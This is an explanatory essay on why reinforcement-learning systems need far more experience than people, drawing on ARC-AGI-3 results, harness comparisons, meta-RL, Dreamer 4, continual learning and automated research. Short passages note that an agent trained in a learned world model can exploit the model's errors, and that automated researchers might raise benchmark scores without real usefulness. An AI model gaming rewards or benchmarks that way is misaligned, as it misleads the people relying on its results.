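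Single changes to the game slowed people substantially. When Dubey and colleagues hid the main cues about objects together, players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller version of the game. Most of the changes barely affected it because it had never used those cues, but it did slow down when similar objects no longer looked alike.

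In this game, visual knowledge made people at least ten times as fast. Their priors as a whole may help more than this, because even in the hardest version people expected objects to persist and knew how to find their way around a space. Everyone has some priors, so the experiment could not measure how fast people would learn without any.

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis and colleagues gave a program general concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. The program had to work out the rules of each new game itself, and it learned Atari-style games about as efficiently as people did.

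Together, the two studies suggest that much of people's speed at such games comes from what they already know. The result also weakens the claim that people must have a far better learning method, because the program learned about as quickly as they did using a known method and suitable concepts. It reveals little about deep learning, however, because the program was not a neural network. Its designers wrote the concepts in by hand, and the study does not show how much experience a network would need to acquire them.

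### Learning to drive

A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas developers train self-driving systems for years on billions of miles of data. At 30 miles an hour, 30 hours of lessons cover 900 miles, so one billion miles is about 1.1 million times as much.

The usual reply is that the teenager has already spent 17 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. At 15 waking hours a day, that is 93,000 hours, and counting all of it as driving practice would lower the ratio to about 360. The first ratio leaves out nearly everything the teenager knew before the lessons, while the second counts even time spent playing with building blocks as driving practice. The right ratio is somewhere between the two, but that range is too wide to be much use in a forecast.

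Steven Byrnes accepts that comparing the lessons with the fleet's mileage is unfair, but he argues that earlier experience isn't the teenager's only advantage. If it were, developers could teach a machine to drive by letting a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then giving it 30 hours in a car. Byrnes says no existing algorithm could learn to drive this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

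A defender of current methods replied that the resulting system might be too big to fit in a car. He or she gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car hardware. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the teenager's lessons but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. The defender agreed that developers still lack some of the ideas needed to make a machine learn to drive the way a person does.

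Byrnes's argument is more persuasive about existing methods than about what larger systems could do. Nobody has built such a driver, but this is weaker evidence if nobody has seriously tried at the necessary scale, and a company that already has a fleet of cars can collect more miles instead.

### Scoring puzzles by the number of moves

Driving lessons are a poor test because nobody can control what the learners already know. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, to reduce this problem (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and agents. ARC Prize explained during an early trial that only a player's first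 run counts, so the test measures learning instead of memory.

Each level has its own score:

S = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of moves the machine made and h is the human baseline. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. A cap limits how much a machine can gain by beating the baseline. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

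Suppose the baseline is 10 moves on every level. A machine finishes the first four levels in 10, 20, 15 and 40 moves and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 44%, 6% and 0%, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.44 + 4 × 0.06 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 21%

It completed four levels out of five, but the squared penalty and the missing last level removed most of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring counts moves but not the computation between them, so a machine can think for as long as it likes. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures sample efficiency but not compute efficiency.

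Most people would not score 100% either. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester scored 48%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people, so the baseline still rests on a good-sized sample.

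### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four models above 97%.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 7.8% |
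| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2, provider adapter | 100% |

The progress is less general than it looks from the table. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, which uses static puzzles with worked examples. It scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-3 competition, which requires open-source entries that run offline, scored 72.56%.

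With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need more moves than people even after they could solve the games.

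Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Two harnesses and the same model

A harness is the software that shows the model each frame, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI investigated the official harness after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but each turn it had to work out the game again without the reasoning behind those moves.

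OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used a sixth as many output tokens as before.

ARC Prize later ran Astra in two setups on its semi-private games, which developers cannot see. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

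| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where the adapter run with reasoning effort set to none still beat the best standard run by 34 points. Keeping the model's earlier work therefore mattered more than extra reasoning at each turn. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The autumn scores for other companies' models are comparable with Astra's only where the harness was the same.

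ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because the harness gives every company's model the same interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to work from its own notes. The standard harness is therefore suitable for ranking models, but the adapter is fairer for comparing a model with people, because human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next.

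When a harness contains strategies for particular games, the person who wrote it has done some of the learning. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built around a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Without independent verification, it is hard to know how much of that improvement would carry over to unseen games.

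### What the models had practised

The test fixes the task and the unit of experience, but outsiders do not know what the models practised beforehand. A developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something similar had already happened with the two earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle from those tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although its prompt did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour.

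To guard against this, ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones. Astra is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it could still have practised extensively at working out unfamiliar grid games. The human testers had practice too, since many had presumably played video games for years. Still, the scores show that some trained models can now learn a new game of this kind in as few moves as a person, however much training they needed first.

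ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games are also short, with the testers' successful attempts taking a median of 8.1 minutes, so the results give little indication of how a model would compare with a person on a skill that takes weeks of practice.

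## Judging the ways reinforcement learning could close the gap

There are five main proposals for closing the gap. Developers could accept that models need enormous amounts of practice and spread the cost over many users. They could train models to learn faster within a session, let them practise in a learned simulation, or keep training them after release. Or they could use AI systems to look for a better learning algorithm. The first four proposals have some evidence behind them, but the last rests mostly on argument.

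### Practising at enormous scale

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel presents the optimists' argument that however much practice a model needs, its developer has to train it only once and can spread the cost over billions of user sessions. Patel doubts that practice at enormous scale is enough.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on training, half of it on reinforcement learning, and people use the model for 10 billion sessions. Training then costs 20 cents per session. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise this to $1.10, and a hundred times as much to about $10, if costs rise in proportion to compute. Many users would pay that for a more capable model. But if Ord is right that a GPT-sized step takes a million times more reinforcement learning, the cost would be $100,000 per session.

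The cost per user also depends on how many people need the same skill. Suppose building practice environments for one skill and training on them costs $1 million, while teaching the skill to an employee takes 20 hours at $50 an hour.

| Skill | Workplaces that need it | Cost of training the model, per workplace | Cost of teaching one employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a common spreadsheet program | 10 million | $0.10 | $1,000 |
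| Using a specialist accounting package | 10,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Following an unusual industry procedure | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Reading the slides of one laboratory | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The last row is based on a conversation that Patel (2025) describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist said that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that deep learning could easily handle this. Patel argues that nobody would pay for a separate training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He agrees that it makes sense to train every model to use browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

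Patel also argues that there is little point in training models on one office program after another if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He takes the developers' spending on such training as a sign that they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

The spending is weak evidence of what developers expect, because a company unsure when a better learner will arrive still has a reason to sell spreadsheet skills in the meantime. The practice may also help models learn on the job later. Patel accepts this in his later essay, saying that reinforcement learning has made agents competent enough to start getting real experience.

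In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) raises the more basic objection that developers lack the data for most kinds of practice. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but most other workers leave only descriptions of what they did. Reed compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Better sample efficiency would not help without relevant examples to learn from. He also doubts that simulations can supply the missing data, because nobody knows how customers or voters will respond to something new until they do.

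Patel adds that a task has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. This may explain why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary software than to write code, even though a program can check the results of both. A developer can make many copies of a code repository, but Amazon would block thousands of agents from practising on its checkout page. Models that write good code may soon be able to build realistic copies of such websites, but nobody can rerun an election or a new business thousands of times to find out which decision mattered.

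The strongest reply to Reed is that models do not need to practise every task separately if what they learn carries over. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that some of it does, at least in short games with fixed rules, but maths training improved some other skills and worsened others. Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess. He expects the data to become available once companies use models widely, so his argument is mainly about where models will have to practise.

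A developer could test this by leaving whole occupations out of training and measuring performance on them as the number of practice environments grows. If performance on those occupations keeps rising, adding environments can make up for missing data. If each new skill still needs its own environment, the cost per skill will stay high and the last row of the table will apply to much of the economy.

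### Training models to learn within a session

Meta-reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting better at an unfamiliar task over several attempts. After training, the model learns each new task in context.

DeepMind showed that this could work on a large scale with its Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Training followed these steps:

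1. Choose a task in a simulated 3D world, where some rules may be hidden. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch.
2. Give the agent between one and six trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory.
3. Update the parameters using the rewards from the trials. An agent that experiments early can earn more later, so training favours useful experiments.
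4. Choose further tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at its current level.

DeepMind drew the tasks from a pool of 25 billion and trained the agent for 100 billion steps, which is at least a century of play. It then tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks of the same kind, and extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of them. On 30 hand-designed tasks, the agent improved about as quickly as human players, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The agent failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in its training.

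Larger networks, longer memories and a larger pool of tasks all improved the agent's ability to adapt. The trends for network size and memory length roughly followed power laws, but they covered no more than three orders of magnitude.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to language models by training Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle and Minesweeper, with three attempts at each puzzle. The reward was the number of successful attempts. They tested the models on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, which were not in the training set. The 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-5.2 and did far better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compared the two kinds of training at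 equal compute and found that extra attempts raised scores more after meta-reinforcement learning.

Lin and colleagues measure learning by regret, the difference between the best possible total score and the expected one:

regret = T · J* − (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)

T is the number of attempts, J* is the best possible average score per attempt, and G₁ to G_T are the expected scores on each attempt. If J* is 1 and there are three attempts, a learner whose success rate rises from 20% to 60% to 90% has a regret of 3 − 1.7 = 1.3. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on every attempt has a better regret of 1.2, although it has learned nothing. Assessing this route therefore requires looking at the improvement between attempts as well as total regret. Lin and colleagues also report the success rate for each attempt.

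Both experiments used short tasks that the learner could repeat. Workers rarely get three identical attempts at a task, and the relevant experience may span months. A language model also needs a lot of memory to keep its experience in context. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes per token of context. By his estimate, an hour of video takes about a million tokens, or 320 gigabytes. At that rate, six months of full-time work, about 1,000 hours, would need 320 terabytes for a single user.

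Optimists reply that better architectures will make much longer contexts practical. Patel agrees that there are many promising ways to compress what a model stores. He is less sure that models will use a long context well, and cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that performance may degrade when a model works with longer contexts than it trained on. *CL-bench* (2026) tested whether models could learn new material from their prompts and apply it. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of 1,899 tasks. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so that figure probably understates what current models can do.

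A more demanding test would give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar work for several weeks and compare how quickly each improves. If the model improved as fast as the person without changing its parameters, most of the remaining problem would be how much memory the model needs. If it levelled off after a few days while the person kept improving, a longer context would probably not be enough.

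### Practising inside a learned world model

A person can often work out that an action would be a mistake without trying it. A world model gives a machine a similar ability by predicting the result of each possible action. The machine can then practise on the predictions, which is useful when real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous.

In Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, the test was to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers trained their agent, Dreamer 4, in three stages:

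1. The world model learned to predict the next video frame from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The agent learned to imitate successful parts of the recordings and to predict rewards for 20 smaller tasks, such as making a particular tool.
3. The agent practised inside the world model, which generated the result of each action. Reinforcement learning strengthened the actions that led to higher predicted rewards.

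Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. It found diamonds in only seven games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. An agent that started from Gemma 3 and only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4 also had help from a fixed list of prompts that specified which smaller task to attempt next.

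| Agent | Recorded play (hours) | Web video (hours) | Live play (hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's VPT, imitation only | 2,500 | 270,000 | 0 | Mostly reached sticks, an early step |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 2,500 | 270,000 | 194,000 | Diamonds |
| Dreamer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | Diamonds, with simplified controls |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | Diamonds in 0.7% of games |

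Dreamer 3, an earlier system described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned without human examples but had to play the real game. Dreamer 4 avoided live play by learning from people who already knew what to do. Neither result shows how much experience a person would need to learn the game from scratch.

Another experiment by Hafner and colleagues suggests that world models could learn mostly from ordinary video. They trained a model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. It predicted the effects of actions almost as well as a model given all the actions by one measure of image quality, and 85% as well by another. If this works for other activities, a robot might learn how the world behaves from web video and need much less data of its own.

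Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games of self-play. If researchers showed that it needed only 100 games with a real simulator and could imagine the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. He adds that people mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings while they replay a memory or imagine a chess game, so their imagined practice takes the place of other experience. One reply is that people may also simulate events unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

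He accepts that imagined practice is useful to someone who has plenty of compute but little data. A forecaster can handle the disagreement by reporting real and imagined experience separately. The amount of real experience determines how many robots break during training, while the total matters for compute and for claims that a machine learns like a person. The same distinction applies to EfficientZero V2's two hours of Atari play.

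The predictions also have to be accurate. When a human player tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, 14 worked correctly, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model's context covers only 9.6 seconds, while a typical search for a diamond in Minecraft takes about 20 minutes, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. An agent can learn to exploit such errors, and its skills would then fail in the real game. Customers and voters, unlike Minecraft, don't follow fixed rules, and Reed's objection to simulating them applies to learned world models too.

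Patel suggests a version of this for language models, which he calls "dreaming". A model would spend large amounts of compute building practice environments that resemble one user's work, then train in them. He calls this much more speculative than the other methods he discusses. To find out whether it works, a developer could hold the real experience from one workplace fixed, increase only the imagined practice, and test the model on real tasks there. If performance levelled off early, the simulation would be the bottleneck, and more compute would not help.

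### Learning after deployment

The parameters of most language models stop changing after release. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build systems that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains many other agents. Anything a system knows is therefore a rough approximation, and the most useful approximation depends on the part of the world the system is dealing with. They conclude that a system must keep updating its knowledge, however much it learned beforehand.

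The main technical problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network already knows. A model with two parameters can show how this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the parameters w₁ and w₂ both start at 1. For an old task with inputs (1, 0), it correctly gives 1. A new task with inputs (1, 1) requires an answer of 3, but the model gives 2, so the error is 1. Training changes each parameter by its step size times the error times its input.

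| Step sizes for w₁ and w₂ | New parameters | Answer to the new task (should be 3) | Answer to the old task (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 and 0.98 | 1.02 and 1.98 | 3 | 1.02 |

Both updates solve the new task, but the first ruins performance on the old one. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", and he would start by giving every parameter its own step size, as in the second row. The system would have to learn these step sizes, which is easy with two parameters but much harder with a trillion. He would also keep adding new units with random starting values, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Sutton and his colleagues call this continual backprop.

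Javed says that developers cannot apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from the beginning, so that it could learn how to learn along with everything else. No one has yet done this at a large scale, so Sutton's claim of a cure is still a prediction.

Other researchers are trying to reduce forgetting in existing models. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer to it, while the student sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The researchers show that one version of this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for every token:

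reward = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher assigns the name of the right software tool a probability of 80% and the student assigns it 10%, the reward for that token is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the teacher's probability for a token is half the student's, the reward is about −0.7. The rewards are computed from these probabilities, so no separate program has to check the answer.

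In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters had to choose the right software tool. It succeeded 42% of the time on its own. As the teacher, it succeeded 100% of the time, but it had been shown a correct answer to the same question. The teacher's behaviour differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained directly on the expert answers. Smaller changes tend to cause less forgetting.

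The researchers then trained a model on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical questions. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each skill fell once training moved on. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) used a related method, which balanced learning a coding task with keeping older abilities better than GRPO did.

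Three skills are far fewer than an employee picks up in a year. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) treats nearly seamless continual learning as a claim, and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) still describes forgetting as a practical problem. Preventing forgetting also does not by itself make a model learn from less data. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model could absorb news about natural disasters, the articles came to about 200,000 tokens, but the question-and-answer set the researchers made from them for ordinary fine-tuning was about five times as large.

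Patel considers this the central difficulty. Cursor, which makes a code editor, already updates its autocomplete model based on how people use it, but that model learns one objective from more than 400 million requests a day. A single company produces far less data, and much of what a worker there has to learn applies nowhere else. Self-distillation could help, because a model that has learned something in a long session can teach a copy that lacks that context. But it can pass on only what it learned during the session, so this approach depends on the previous work on learning in context.

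In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects replies to an earlier essay by Patel. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that people also learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and updating. He thinks models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each update, but that these differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking. Mowshowitz thinks that large contexts, good notes and better tools could replace much of this learning. Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written advice to the next. Mowshowitz replies that a user can rerun the same model as often as necessary and give it far longer instructions.

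In the cleanest test, one model would work at one company for three months and learn only from what happened there. Researchers would then clear its context and test it on that company's work and on its older skills. If it had improved as much as a new employee would and kept its other abilities, this route would have largely succeeded. If it improved only when the developer pooled data from thousands of companies, it would still be a useful product, but it would need more experience than a person to learn.

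### Asking AI systems to find a better algorithm

The remaining proposal is to automate AI research and have the automated researchers find a more efficient learning method. Developers would then need current methods only until they had trained good automated researchers. AI research suits those methods better than most work does, because much of it is writing and testing code.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made this argument in his reply to Patel. At the time, the two mostly agreed about when AI systems would master long software tasks. But Patel gave even odds that a model would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected superhuman AI programmers to speed up research so much that advances that seemed years away would arrive within months.

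The argument makes four assumptions:

- Current training can produce good researchers, even though they learn new skills inefficiently.
- A much better algorithm exists, and it is close enough to known ideas for such researchers to find it.
- They have enough compute to test their ideas at a useful scale.
- Their tests can identify an algorithm that will also work outside the laboratory.

In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel rejects the first way because he finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. His argument is not decisive, because a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it. Evolution produced human learning without being able to learn as people do. But evolution had an enormous number of trials, and automated researchers would need a good substitute for them.

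Reed disputes the last assumption, arguing that researchers cannot tell which of two continual-learning algorithms is better without trying them on varied real problems. An isolated group of AI systems might keep raising its benchmark scores without making models more useful. For example, he says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Automated researchers could still use existing games, old company records and unfamiliar puzzles to rule out poor algorithms, but they would probably need real workplaces to choose among the best ones.

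We can't predict from a scaling law when any of this will happen, because the date of an invention is not one of its variables. An algorithm that needed a thousandth of the data for the same loss could leave β in the corrected Chinchilla formula unchanged and lower B from about 2,085 to about 166. The curve fitted to runs with the old method can show how much a new algorithm would have to improve on it, but not whether anyone will find one.

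A forecaster who instead extends the historical rate of algorithmic progress assumes that a series of small improvements can close the gap, which is one of the points in dispute.

The alternative is to estimate the chance of a discovery directly. If the chance is 10% a year, it is 41% over five years. If automation triples the pace of research, the annual chance rises to 27% and the five-year chance to 79%. Both the 10% and the tripling are guesses, and the tripling also assumes that shortages of compute or good test problems do not slow the researchers.

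The best early evidence for this route would be an algorithm, found mainly by AI systems, that greatly reduced the real experience needed to learn unfamiliar tasks. Other groups would have to reproduce the result, and the reduction would have to hold as the models grew. Faster coding and cheaper training runs would be much weaker evidence. If coding kept getting faster and training runs cheaper for several years while models still needed as many examples to learn each new skill, this route would look considerably less promising.
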